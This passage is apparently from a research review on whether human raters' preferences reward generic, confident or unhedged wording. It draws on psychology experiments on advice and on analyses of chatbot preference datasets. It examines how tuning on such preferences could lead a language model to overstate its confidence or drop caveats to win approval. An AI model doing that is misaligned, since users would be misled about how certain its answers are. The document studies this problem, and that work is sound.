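The past tense had no reliable effect on any of the four judgments, and it scored slightly higher than the generic on importance. The 95% confidence interval for that difference, calculated from the standard error Clelland and Haigh report, runs from 0.22 points in favor of the past tense to 0.01 points in favor of the generic. The experiment was small, but it nearly rules out an advantage of "helps" over "helped" when people read one headline at a time.

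These averages also allow a rough guess at how such readers would choose as raters. The standard errors imply that individual ratings of importance varied by about one point, after allowing for differences between people and between headlines. If a rater formed a separate impression of each of two headlines, with that much variation, and picked the one that seemed more important, they would choose the generic version over the "some" version about 54% of the time and over the past-tense version about 47% of the time. A reward model that fitted the 54% exactly would add 0.16 points for the generic version, half of what it would add at 58%.

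The calculation assumes that raters care only about importance, which is surely wrong. It may also understate the effect, because Study 4a suggests that readers react more strongly when they see the two wordings side by side.

### Whether anyone notices the tense

Tense largely determined the coders' judgments in the 2025 experiment. If readers don't react to the difference between "controlled" and "controls", their choices are unlikely to have taught a model to prefer "controls".

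Clelland and Haigh suggest that the results may be reconciled if readers notice the difference between the past tense and a generic only when the two are close together and easy to compare. Raters do see two answers together, which favours the hypothesis. But the summaries in Study 4a were versions of the same text, whereas two chatbot answers usually differ in many ways, including length, layout and content, which makes a change of tense harder to notice. Raters therefore work under only some of the conditions in which the effect returned in the laboratory.

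The same doubt applies to the common advice to write in the past tense. Callanan gives scientists this advice, contrasting "What the 5-year-olds in this study did" with "What 5-year-olds do". But her careful version also contains the words "in this study", which may be the main reason it reads as narrower. Clelland and Haigh conclude that writers who want readers to see a limit must state it outright, for example with "some". A model that learned only to use the past tense, as in "controlled", would score better with the coders of the 2025 experiment, but its readers might get much the same impression.

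### Laypeople, specialists and models on the same conclusions

The 2026 experiment by Peters and colleagues, which compared ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek with people, covered more kinds of reader. Its human participants were 192 laypeople with at most an undergraduate degree and 240 experts with a graduate or professional degree. Of the experts, 57% worked in psychology and 27% in biomedicine.

A psychology specialist and a medical specialist each chose nine conclusions from recent articles in their field's leading journals. The conclusions included "Asking more questions, especially follow-up questions, increases interpersonal liking" and "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Every participant saw six conclusions as bare generics, six in the past tense and six with a hedge. Four of the hedged conclusions began with "the study suggests that" and two contained "might".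 Participants did not see the articles or any details of their samples.

Besides scope and credibility, participants rated "impact", meaning how likely they were to read more about the finding, share it or use it in their own thinking. Peters and colleagues predicted that generics would get the highest ratings on all three five-point scales. The table shows how far the ratings for the other wordings differed from those for the generic, averaged over all participants and both models.

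| Rating | Past tense compared with generic | Hedged compared with generic |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | −0.36 | −0.30 |
| Credibility | +0.05 | −0.14 |
| Impact | −0.05 | −0.07 |

Readers saw generics as broader and slightly more worth engaging with, though the differences in impact were tiny. Contrary to the prediction, they found past-tense claims a little more credible than generics.

These averages combine groups that reacted differently to the wording. Peters and colleagues report how each group's reactions differed from laypeople's, and weighting the groups by size gives a rough estimate of the laypeople's own reactions. By this estimate, changing the generic to the past tense lowered laypeople's ratings of scope by about a quarter of a point and of impact by about a tenth, and left their ratings of credibility almost unchanged. The small average gain in credibility therefore came mainly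 from psychologists and biomedical researchers. Ordinary users who vote on answers would probably not find the past tense more trustworthy, and might mildly prefer the generic.

Psychologists and biomedical researchers were more sceptical than laypeople. Psychologists rated generics 0.32 points lower for scope and 0.22 points lower for credibility, while biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 and 0.24 points lower. Moving to the past tense also lowered both groups' scope ratings more than it lowered laypeople's, by an extra 0.49 points for psychologists and 0.24 for biomedical researchers.

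Specialists might read a generic claim from their own field as shorthand and assume the usual limits apply, as they would for a past-tense claim. They would then see little difference between "reduces" and "reduced". Or they might read the generic claim literally and distrust it. Peters and colleagues favour the second explanation, because specialists distinguished between the wordings more sharply than laypeople did. If specialists had simply disbelieved the findings, they should have marked every wording down about equally.

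The experts from other disciplines did not differ reliably from laypeople in how broadly they read the generics. Peters and colleagues infer that knowledge of the field, rather than an advanced degree in itself, makes readers careful, which is relevant to any company that hires graduates as raters. The evidence is limited because only about forty participants came from other disciplines, and they were split into two groups.

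The models rated generics higher than laypeople did on every scale, although Peters and colleagues had expected the opposite. On impact, ChatGPT-5's ratings were 0.55 points higher and DeepSeek's 0.42. The same rough weighting suggests that the two models rated the generic and the past tense as almost equal in scope. A language model used in place of a human rater may therefore be even less likely to penalize a change from "was effective" to "is effective".

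### Judging a claim broader and preferring it

These ratings don't show that readers want the broader claim. Someone who says that a generic applies to more people may simply have understood it. The scope scale ran from "only to the people studied" to "all people", and a participant could rate a sentence near "all people" while thinking it claimed too much. A rater comparing two summaries of the dulaglutide trial might see that one is about all people with type 2 diabetes and mark it down for that reason.

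Peters and colleagues doubt that participants were only reporting how broad each sentence sounded, because credibility ratings moved in the opposite direction from scope ratings. But this shows only that readers can tell breadth from credibility. The researchers acknowledge that their questions did not separate a sentence's meaning from what the reader believed.

Judging a finding important comes closer to preferring it, since people usually want to hear about important findings. But a reader can think a result would matter a great deal if true and still prefer a more careful report of it. Clelland writes in a doctoral thesis that generics are "inviting to writers motivated by appeal". Headline writers evidently expect readers to like generics, but that expectation doesn't show what readers would choose if asked.

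Peters and colleagues ended by asking people to choose the best wording for a significant, medium-sized result. The options were that a treatment "is", "might be" or "was" effective, or that "this study suggests" it is effective. Of those who answered, 64% picked "this study suggests" and 16% picked the past tense, "was". The generic "is" came last, with 6%. Laypeople and experts answered similarly.

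Participants' reasons leave little doubt that many people dislike an unqualified generic when they think about it. One called it "overconfident". Others objected to "might" because a writer needs no study to say that something might work, and to "was" because it could mean that the treatment has since stopped working. ChatGPT-5 picked the generic in about half of its responses, and its explanations included the objection that hedging can "dilute the message". Like the participants, DeepSeek mostly chose "this study suggests", in 56% of its responses.

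The 64% figure is good evidence that people prefer some caution to none, but much weaker evidence that they prefer a narrow scope to a wide one. "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" still makes a generic claim about the treatment. The words "This study suggests" lower the certainty and tie the claim to a single study, but they don't specify which patients took part, at what dose or for how long. Only 16% chose the past-tense option, which was the only one without a present-tense claim about the treatment, and no option named a group of patients.

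It is also hard to reconcile with the ratings from the same survey, in which hedged conclusions scored lower than generics on credibility and impact. Peters and colleagues suggest that "might" lowered those averages. This is possible, but only a third of the hedged conclusions contained "might". If "the study suggests" had not lowered credibility at all, "might" would have had to lower it by about 0.42 points to produce the average drop of 0.14. The researchers do not report separate figures for the two hedges.

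Another explanation is that people hold scientists to a standard that doesn't govern their own reactions as readers. The final question put participants in the place of an author, drew their attention to wording, and told them how strong the evidence was. When they rated one conclusion at a time, they responded as readers, and a hedge made the finding seem a little less credible and less worth their attention. The same person could sincerely recommend "this study suggests" and still find the unhedged claim more appealing.

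A rater's choice falls somewhere between these situations. The question about the best wording comes closest in one respect, because participants compared the options directly and chose the best one, not the broadest. Participants in Study 4a also compared versions directly, but they chose the more important one, and the generic did better there. The impact scale comes closest to measuring plain interest, although participants rated one conclusion at a time. They rated the generic higher, by a margin that would be hard to detect in any single rater.

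The two direct comparisons gave opposite results, so raters' preferences may depend heavily on what they think "better" means. A rater in a hurry who looks for the more useful answer may respond much as the participants in Study 4a did. A rater who has the trial report open and considers how a careful author would word the finding is more like the 64%. Neither experiment used whole answers to a user's question, and Clelland and Haigh say it is still unknown whether generic wording changes behavior, such as whether people accept a medicine.

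## Whether people prefer confident and precise advisers

Psychologists who study advice can vary how certain an adviser sounds, or how narrow an estimate is, without changing the adviser's accuracy. Participants often choose whom to hire or whose estimate to use, which is closer to a rater's task than judging how important a headline sounds. However, the advisers are human or fictional, and most give short forecasts instead of full answers.

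### When confidence is a good guide

People often take an adviser's confidence as a sign of knowledge. Psychologists call this rule of thumb the confidence heuristic. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to a mathematical model by Thomas and McFadyen. In that model, the rule works well as long as speakers sound about as confident as their knowledge warrants and want the same outcome as their listeners.

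Suppose two friends are choosing a restaurant, and one has heard about both places from her sister. That friend will probably sound surer, and the other does well to defer to her even if she never explains why she is sure. A used-car dealer may sound just as sure that a car will last five years, but the dealer wants to sell the car whether or not that is true.

Bayes' rule shows how much the first condition matters. Suppose half of all speakers know the answer, and 80% of those who know it sound confident, compared with 20% of those who are guessing. A speaker who sounds confident then has an 80% chance of knowing the answer. If 90% of both groups sound confident, the chance falls to 50%, and the listener learns nothing from the tone. A rater likewise learns nothing from the tone of a language model that sounds equally sure of everything, but may still treat confidence as a sign of knowledge,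 as works with people.

Pulford and colleagues tested the rule on pairs of students who earned money for agreeing, and more if they agreed on the right answer. In one experiment, 41 pairs chose which of two shapes was closer in size to a target. One student's target made the choice easy, while the other's was about midway in size between the two shapes. After talking, the pairs chose the answer of the student with strong evidence in 86% of trials and the other student's answer in 8%. In a harder task with faces, the figures were 61% and 32%.

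A third experiment found similar effects in conversation and by instant messaging, so people can pick up confidence without hearing a voice or seeing a face. Raters, who have only text, can presumably do the same. The students could also describe what they saw, so confidence was not the only thing that persuaded them. But those with strong evidence did feel more confident, and deferring to them usually helped. A rater who trusts a confident answer is following a habit that often works.

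### Two advisers with the same record

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) separated confidence from knowledge in three experiments. College students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser gave moderate estimates that were reasonably well calibrated, meaning they roughly matched how often the stocks rose. The other gave extreme, overconfident estimates.

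*WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), a press release from Stone's university, Wake Forest, reports that there were 24 stocks and that both advisers predicted the same number of them correctly. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser.

Two advisers can be right equally often and still differ in how useful their estimates are. Suppose each picks the right direction for 70% of stocks, but one always claims to be 70% sure and the other 95% sure. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a correct pick and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. The moderate adviser averages 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and the overconfident one averages 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.27. Anyone who always answers "50%" scores 0.25, so by this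 measure the overconfident adviser does worse than someone who knows nothing about stocks.

The students seem to have wanted accuracy but misjudged which adviser was accurate. They thought the extreme adviser knew more, and in the third experiment confidence also affected how many correct predictions they believed each adviser had made. Both beliefs were related to which adviser they chose. A rater who makes this mistake is still trying to choose the correct answer.

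People may also prefer extreme estimates because they are easier to use. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) cites earlier work suggesting that people may like extreme confidence because it separates the options more sharply. A student choosing between one stock with a 95% chance of rising and another with a 5% chance has an easier decision than if the chances were 60% and 40%.

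A two-thirds preference is large for preference data. A reward model that fitted it exactly would add 0.69 points for overconfidence, against the earlier estimate of 0.16 for leaving "some" out of a headline. The students' choices are only loosely comparable to a rater's, because the students evaluated advisers over many stocks, while a rater compares single answers. Pulford and colleagues also point out that such research has typically used imaginary decisions with no money at stake.

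### Narrow estimates that miss

Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe a trade-off between the accuracy and the informativeness of an estimate. A wide range is more likely to contain the true value but gives the recipient less information. They examined this trade-off in three studies in which participants ranked estimates by preference. A recipient who values information enough will prefer a narrow range that just misses the true value to a wide one that contains it.

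Suppose a man weighs 163 pounds. One adviser puts his weight between 165 and 170 pounds, and another puts it between 110 and 210. Only the wide range is correct, but most people who needed to know his weight would probably rather have the narrow one. A simple way to express the trade-off is to give each estimate a penalty:

penalty = (distance from the truth to the middle of the range) / (width of the range) + a × ln(width of the range)

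The fraction measures the error relative to the precision the adviser claimed. The logarithm grows as the range widens, and a stands for how much the recipient values information. The middle of the narrow range is 167.5, which is 4.5 pounds from the truth. Its penalty is 4.5/5 + a × ln 5, or 0.90 + 1.61a. The penalty for the wide range is 3/100 + a × ln 100, or 0.03 + 4.61a. The narrow range has the lower penalty whenever a is above 0.29.

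If the narrow estimate had been 195 to 200 pounds, its error term would be 34.5/5, or 6.90, and a recipient would prefer it only if a were above 2.29. A recipient whose a is 1 would therefore prefer the narrow estimate when it just misses, but not when it is this far off.

That recipient has to know the man's weight. A rater who doesn't know it can compare only the widths of the ranges, and "195 to 200" is as narrow as "165 to 170". Unless the number looks implausible, a wild guess will beat a wider range as easily as a near miss would. Preferring informative estimates may be harmless when the recipient later learns the truth, but in a rater it can reward unsupported precision.

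In a later paper, Yaniv and Foster (1997) argue that any standard for judging estimates should consider the people who use them as well as those who make them. On this view, an adviser whose ranges are too narrow may be trying to be helpful. In a co-written essay, Matthew Mandelkern defends narrow guesses in a similar way. A person asked who will win the Republican nomination can answer "Trump" or "Trump or DeSantis". The longer answer is more likely to be right, but the shorter one is more informative.

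This is a good defence of guessing when both sides know they are dealing with a guess. It is weaker when the recipient takes "165 to 170" as a range that almost certainly contains the truth, because the range is then an overclaim.

### Ranges, probabilities and "I'm not sure"

People may dislike an adviser who seems unsure without disliking advice that admits uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons (2018) tested this in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* with 11 studies and 4,806 participants. Participants forecast an uncertain event after receiving advice. In nine studies they then rated the advice, and in the other two they chose between advisers.

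As in earlier research, participants rated confident advisers more favourably than advisers who said they were "not sure". But they did not rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes, stating a numerical probability or calling one event "more likely" than another. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, most participants who chose directly between two advisers preferred the one who included uncertainty. However, participants disliked it when an adviser who otherwise seemed confident added "probably".

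An adviser might say "I'm not sure, but I think the home team will win" or "The home team has a 70% chance of winning." Both statements allow for a defeat, but the first sounds like an admission of ignorance and the second like knowledge of the odds. If 70% is a fair estimate, a rater who prefers the second statement has not rewarded overclaiming.

In further experiments, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) asked participants to choose between their own forecast and an adviser's. In all but one of these experiments, participants were more likely to take the adviser's forecast when it came with a confidence interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

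This can be reconciled with the trade-off that Yaniv and Foster describe, because an interval around an estimate adds information, whereas a wide range alone is less informative. In the dulaglutide trial, "1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 1.9" should persuade readers at least as well as "1.4 points" alone. "Somewhere between 0.8 and 1.9 points" might be less persuasive than either.

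Gaertig and Simmons's finding that well-expressed uncertainty can compete with a flat prediction is harder to reconcile with Price and Stone's experiments, where both advisers gave probabilities and most students still preferred the more extreme one. An adviser who states uncertainty as a number can evidently still lose to a rival who states a higher number. Gaertig and Simmons's finding does not show that the level of confidence stops mattering.

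The preference for confident advisers may also depend on who is judging. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. They also found that an adviser making several predictions can seem more expert by varying the stated confidence, even if this lowers the average. A long answer from a language model contains many claims, so a model might likewise seem more expert by stating some firmly and others tentatively.

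In Price and Stone's third experiment, however, students with a stronger "need for cognition", meaning they enjoy thinking hard, were more inclined towards the overconfident adviser. Enjoying thought is not the same trait as being reflective, but the conflicting result makes it unsafe to assume that choosing thoughtful raters would remove the preference.

*"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (*Cognition*, 2024) suggests that the grammar of a confident statement may also affect its credibility. When a model writes that a drug "is effective", its wording is closer to the impersonal form, which mentions no speaker whose knowledge a reader might question.

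### What happens when errors come to light

Confidence can also count against an adviser. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and Hastie tested how people judge witnesses who make mistakes. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, people judged testimony about a car accident from a confident witness and an unconfident one, and at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible.

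The mistake was unrelated to the accident, so people were using one error to judge how far to trust the witness's confidence in general. In later work, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney had participants choose between two opposing witnesses, and concluded that people assume confidence indicates accuracy until they get evidence about whether a speaker's confidence and accuracy match. After that, people care more about the match than about confidence or accuracy alone.

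*Confidence as an expression of commitment* (Vullioud et al., 2017) explains why people might penalize confident advisers who turn out to be wrong. Someone who sounds sure stakes their reputation on being right, which gives listeners a reason to believe them. In three experiments, two people gave the same advice, one confidently and one not. Participants were more likely to follow the confident person, but once the advice turned out to be bad, they trusted the unconfident person more. Confident advisers also lost more trust than advisers whom participants had followed for their competence.

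Sah and colleagues measured how much this correction depends on feedback. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, guessed the weights of ten people from head-and-shoulders photographs. A fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen full-body pictures, gave a ten-pound range and a confidence level, which averaged 95% for confident advisers and 30% for unconfident ones. For the first five photographs, each adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time.

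When the adviser was right, participants gave the confident one an average credibility rating of 4.00 out of 5 and the unconfident one 3.67. When the adviser was wrong, the confident one got 2.23 and the unconfident one 2.84. Confidence lowered an inaccurate adviser's rating by 0.61 points, almost twice the 0.33 points it added to an accurate adviser's rating.

In the second study, 377 people judged five photographs. After each one, some got free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, some got none, and some could buy it for one lottery ticket. Each photograph could earn them at most two tickets. The table compares confident and unconfident advisers, and half of each group were accurate. "Advice taken" is how far participants moved from their first estimate towards the adviser's, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way.

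| Feedback on accuracy | Credibility: confident | Credibility: unconfident | Advice taken: confident | Advice taken: unconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 3.40 | 3.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 3.54 | 3.20 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | No reliable difference | No reliable difference | 0.77 | 0.54 |

With free feedback, neither difference between confident and unconfident advisers was statistically reliable. Without feedback, confident advisers had a clear advantage on both measures. The unconfident advisers were unconfident only relative to the confident ones, since 30% is about four times the chance of picking the right band out of 14 at random.

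Confidence also discouraged people from checking. Of those who could buy feedback, 53% did so at least once when the adviser was unconfident, but only 35% when the adviser was confident. People who never bought feedback gave much more weight to a confident adviser's advice than to an unconfident one's (0.83 against 0.42), while those who bought it treated the two alike. This last comparison is less reliable than the others because participants chose whether to buy feedback.

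Even without feedback, participants didn't fully trust confident advisers. They rated the credibility of confident advisers at 3.54 when they didn't know how accurate the advisers were, compared with 4.41 when they had seen that the advisers were right.

### Knowing that an adviser is overconfident

Sah and colleagues' advisers were easy to judge because each was always right or always wrong during the rounds with feedback. Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, tested the harder skill of correcting an adviser's stated confidence for that adviser's known habits.

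They explain it with two classmates, Anna and Emma, who each scored 70% on the last mathematics test. Anna had expected 100% and Emma 60%. Now Anna is 90% sure that she can solve an equation, and Emma is 70% sure. Because Anna overestimated her test score by 30 points and Emma underestimated hers by 10, better estimates of their chances are 60% for Anna and 80% for Emma. A student who needs help should therefore ask Emma, even though Anna is more confident.

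In the experiment, 60 people watched pairs of fictional advisers guess which of two pictures showed a certain alien, and saw the right answer after each of 120 rounds. Participants then bet on further rounds in which the advisers disagreed, seeing only each adviser's answer and confidence. They took some account of the advisers' records but did not fully adjust the advisers' stated confidence for them. The more confident adviser had more influence only when that adviser was also well calibrated.

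*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness with artificial advisers. In two experiments, 89 people judged the direction of moving dots with help from seven computer agents that differed in accuracy and in how well their confidence matched that accuracy. Participants adjusted to each agent but used the advice much less well than they could have. They gave too much weight to their own judgments and struggled to apply what they knew about an agent to its individual answers. These errors persisted in the experiment where the researchers told participants each agent's characteristics.

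Warning raters that language models tend to be overconfident may therefore achieve little, because a rater can know this and still fail to discount a confident answer.

### Competition between advisers

*Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011) reports experiments in which advisers tried to sell their advice. The advisers were overconfident even when each was paired with a single customer, and overconfidence helped them sell. Competition with other sellers made them even more overconfident, including when advisers differed in quality.

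Neuroscience Marketing's *Convince with Confidence* describes an advice market that Moore set up. Volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weights, and in each of eight rounds they bought advice from one of four other volunteers after seeing how confident each was. According to Isegoria's *When Confidence Trumps Competence*, buyers tended to choose the more confident advisers even when several rounds had shown those advisers to be less accurate.

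This counts somewhat against the view that feedback removes the preference. Sah and colleagues' participants each had one adviser and could concentrate on that adviser's record, whereas these buyers had to compare four. Perhaps past errors are easier to overlook when a more confident offer is always available.

Advisers can also overstate their confidence as a tactic to gain influence. In *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, 120 people who acted as advisers overstated their confidence, more so when the client was ignoring them. Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, found that an adviser who used a strategy of this kind won more influence over participants than an honest one. Tuning on raters' choices could lead a language model to overstate its confidence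 too, even without such a strategy.

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 specialists in politics and economics over about two decades. He called those who explained events through one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many ideas "foxes". Hedgehogs made more extreme forecasts and were less accurate, especially in long-range forecasts within their own speciality. The experts the media sought out most tended to be more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues.

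Tetlock's data don't show that audiences prefer overconfidence, because editors choose the guests, one big idea is easier to explain in a short interview, and fame may itself make people overconfident. Isegoria also describes an analysis of pundits' followers that comes closer to measuring what audiences want. In that analysis, accurate predictions brought pundits slightly more followers, but confidence had nearly three times as much effect.

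### A rater who sees each answer once

In Sah and colleagues' experiments, confidence helped advisers most when the judge learned nothing about their accuracy. Raters are usually in much the same position, since they move on after each choice. If a confident answer later proves wrong, nobody revises the rating, so the loss of trust that Vullioud and colleagues observed comes too late to affect training.

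Some raters do know the right answer, and others can look it up. Sah and colleagues' second study allows a rough estimate of how many would have to know it before confidence stopped paying. Half of the advisers in the study were right. Confidence raised credibility by 0.34 points without feedback and lowered it by 0.22 points with free feedback. If a share f of raters know which answers are right, the average effect of confidence is

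0.34 × (1 − f) − 0.22 × f

This reaches zero when f is about 0.61, so roughly three raters in five would have to know the truth.

This problem gets worse as answers become more accurate. With free feedback, confidence added 0.14 points for accurate advisers and subtracted 0.59 for inaccurate ones. If 80% of confident answers are right, the average effect among raters who know the truth is 0.8 × 0.14 − 0.2 × 0.59, or almost zero, while confidence still gains points with raters who don't. Better models could therefore be penalized less for sounding sure, even though their errors may be the ones raters find hardest to check.

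These figures come from credibility ratings, not choices between answers, and the loss of 0.22 points was not statistically reliable on its own. The gap between 95% and 30% confidence is also much wider than the gap between most pairs of chatbot answers. Unlike those participants, a rater comparing two answers can see where they disagree, which might prompt the rater to check because at least one answer may be wrong.

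But checking takes time, so raters are in a similar position to the participants who had to pay for feedback, who were least likely to pay when the adviser sounded sure. Experiments with model answers can test whether raters behave the same way. If they do, a careful answer fares worst when it opens with "I'm not sure" and appears next to a confident error that the rater can't quickly check. A careful answer that gives an estimate with its interval should fare much better.

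## What preference data show about decisive and actionable answers

In the experiments on advice, researchers controlled what the advisers said and how sure they sounded. Preference data are closer to what developers train on, because they record choices between complete answers. But nobody wrote those answers to differ only in certainty, advice or scope, so researchers have to measure the differences afterwards and see which correlate with raters' choices.

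### Reading a preference from choices

Counting how often hedged answers beat unhedged ones can mislead researchers about whether raters dislike hedges, because the answers may also differ in length. Suppose raters ignore hedges but pick the longer answer 60% of the time, and the hedged answer is longer in 80% of pairs. The hedged answer then wins 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of the time, so the raters seem to like hedging. In pairs of equal length, it would win only half the time.

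A regression makes this comparison across all pairs at once. It estimates the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B from the differences between them, such as how much more A hedges and how many more words it has. Each difference gets a coefficient, which measures how the odds that the rater picks A change when that difference grows and the others stay the same. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with the gap between the two scores split into a contribution from each difference.

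In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a program to find the differences between paired answers in seven datasets, rather than deciding in advance which differences to measure, as most researchers do. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that captures much of its meaning, and subtracted the numbers for answer B from those for answer A. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to reconstruct each of these differences using only about four of 32 features per pair. Because of this limit, each feature tends to represent one recognizable contrast, such as an answer with emojis against one without. This step does not use the raters' choices.

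Next, to describe each feature in words, Movva and colleagues showed a language model five pairs of answers in which the feature was strong and asked what distinguished the answers. A second model then marked which answer better fitted the description in 300 other pairs. The researchers kept a description only if these marks correlated significantly with the feature's values.

Only then did they bring in the choices, with a separate regression for each feature:

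P(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γx)

σ is the logistic function, z is the feature's value for the pair, and x is the difference in word count. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning for a given difference in length, γ measures how strongly length is associated with winning for a given value of the feature, and α captures any overall preference for answer A.

The researchers report each result as the change in answer A's win rate between pairs where B has more of the feature and pairs where A does. Because they shuffled the order of the answers, an effect of 8 percentage points means that the answer with more of the feature wins only about 54% of the time and the other answer 46%. A reward model that fitted those choices exactly would add 0.16 points to the answer's score for the feature, as much as for dropping "some" from a health headline. An effect of 14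 percentage points means a split of 57% to 43%, or 0.28 points of reward.

The features predict raters' choices moderately well. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they score 0.67 on average, compared with 0.77 for a reward model trained on the same data. They do worst on HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset about helpful and harmless answers, scoring 0.59 compared with the reward model's 0.79. The list of features therefore misses much of what those raters wanted.

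### Hedging an answer and failing to give one

The table lists the features most closely related to certainty. Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can ask two unnamed models a question and vote on their answers. In PRISM, people from many countries discussed their values and controversial topics with 21 models. Community Alignment has a similar purpose, but all its answers come from one model that the researchers told to express diverse values. The Reddit data compare comments written by people and treat upvotes as choices. PKU-SafeRLHF is a safety dataset with many harmful requests.

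| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 | 12% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 | 22% |
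| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 | 12% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gives a definitive answer or guidance instead of hedging or refusing | +9 | 12% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Uses hedging and tentative language instead of assertive statements | +3 | 12% |

The largest penalties are for features that mix honest doubt with evasion, which weakens the support that most of these figures seem to give the rater hypothesis. A feature described as "expresses uncertainty or deflects" could cover both "I don't know much about diabetes drugs, what do you think?" and "The drug probably lowers blood sugar, though the trial lasted only 26 weeks." A rater has good reason to reject the first answer but little reason to reject the second.

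The feature in the last row comes closest to isolating hedging, and the hedged answers did slightly better. The 3-point gain is almost certainly too small to be significant, since ten other features in that dataset had larger effects and only seven of its 16 features reached significance. Still, the raters show no sign of disliking tentative language when the feature's description does not also mention refusal.

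Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, separated the two more directly. They analyzed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated up to four answers to the same opening prompt from 1 to 100. They used word lists to count caution and caveat phrases separately from refusals and disclaimers about being an AI. Their regression compared answers within each conversation and controlled for ten other features of the text, as well as the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position on the screen.

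An increase of one standard deviation in refusal or disclaimer language went with a rating 2.14 points lower. For caution phrases, the effect was 0.05 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.4. Length had a much larger effect, at 5.56 points. In the same dataset, Movva and colleagues found a penalty of 10 points for expressing uncertainty instead of answering. The simplest explanation for these results is that raters minded not getting an answer but had little objection to caveats.

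The word list is a crude measure, though. Chen and colleagues designed it as a proxy for safety, but it was almost unrelated to how safe people thought an answer was. A warning to see a doctor and an admission that a trial was small could both count as caution, even though raters might like one and dislike the other.

PRISM also shows that decisiveness can count against an answer. Asserting definitive opinions lowered the win rate by 8 points, but declining to express an opinion on controversial topics lowered it by 14. On subjects such as abortion and religion, people wanted the model to engage with the question and stay balanced. Few of them would have seen a firm opinion on abortion as a sign of expertise, but a firm answer about a drug or a tax form might well look like one.

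### Plain statements do best

The earlier evidence that raters penalize uncertainty comes from Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They searched four preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and one of human judgments on summaries, for phrases that weaken a claim, such as "I'm not sure", or strengthen it, such as "I'm certain". They compared how often these phrases appeared in the answers raters chose and in those they rejected.

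Weakening phrases appeared in 4.47% of chosen answers and 5.02% of rejected ones, and strengthening phrases appeared in 2.72% and 2.95%. In direct comparisons, raters chose answers with weakening phrases 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. They chose plain answers 9% more often than strengthened ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of added certainty.

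People take a plain statement as a confident one. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants the opening words of an AI system's answers to hard questions about capital cities. Participants relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when it began with a strengthening phrase, and just as often when it had no marker of confidence or doubt. A model can therefore sound sure by leaving out "perhaps". In the dulaglutide example, raters with these preferences might teach a model to drop "the study suggests", even though they would not teach it to write "beyond all doubt".

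The differences are small, however, and the researchers did not control for the length or content of the answers. Their weakening phrases also include both statements about the speaker and statements about the world, which Gaertig and Simmons found people treat differently. Raters who penalize "I'm not sure" may therefore not penalize a range such as "between 0.8 and 1.9 points".

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) did find a preference for confidence. They took 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from the summer of 2024 and, for each of 40 traits, had a language model mark which answer in each pair showed more of it. They then measured how far the marks for each trait agreed with users' votes beyond chance, and multiplied the result by the share of pairs in which the trait was relevant. The resulting "strength" runs from −1 to 1.

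Making more confident statements had a strength of 0.10, and acknowledging limitations or uncertainty had a strength of −0.05. If confidence was relevant in half the pairs, 0.10 would mean users picked the more confident answer in 60% of those pairs. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Zhou and colleagues counted phrases such as "I'm certain", whereas a model that judges whole answers can mark a plain statement as the more confident one.

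The confidence figure is hard to interpret for other reasons. The calculation does not control for length, and verbosity had a strength of 0.16. Answers marked as more confident also tended to be marked as more factually correct, which users favoured too, so some users may have chosen confident answers because they were right. When two of the researchers marked about a hundred pairs by hand, they barely agreed beyond chance on whether confidence was relevant to a pair.

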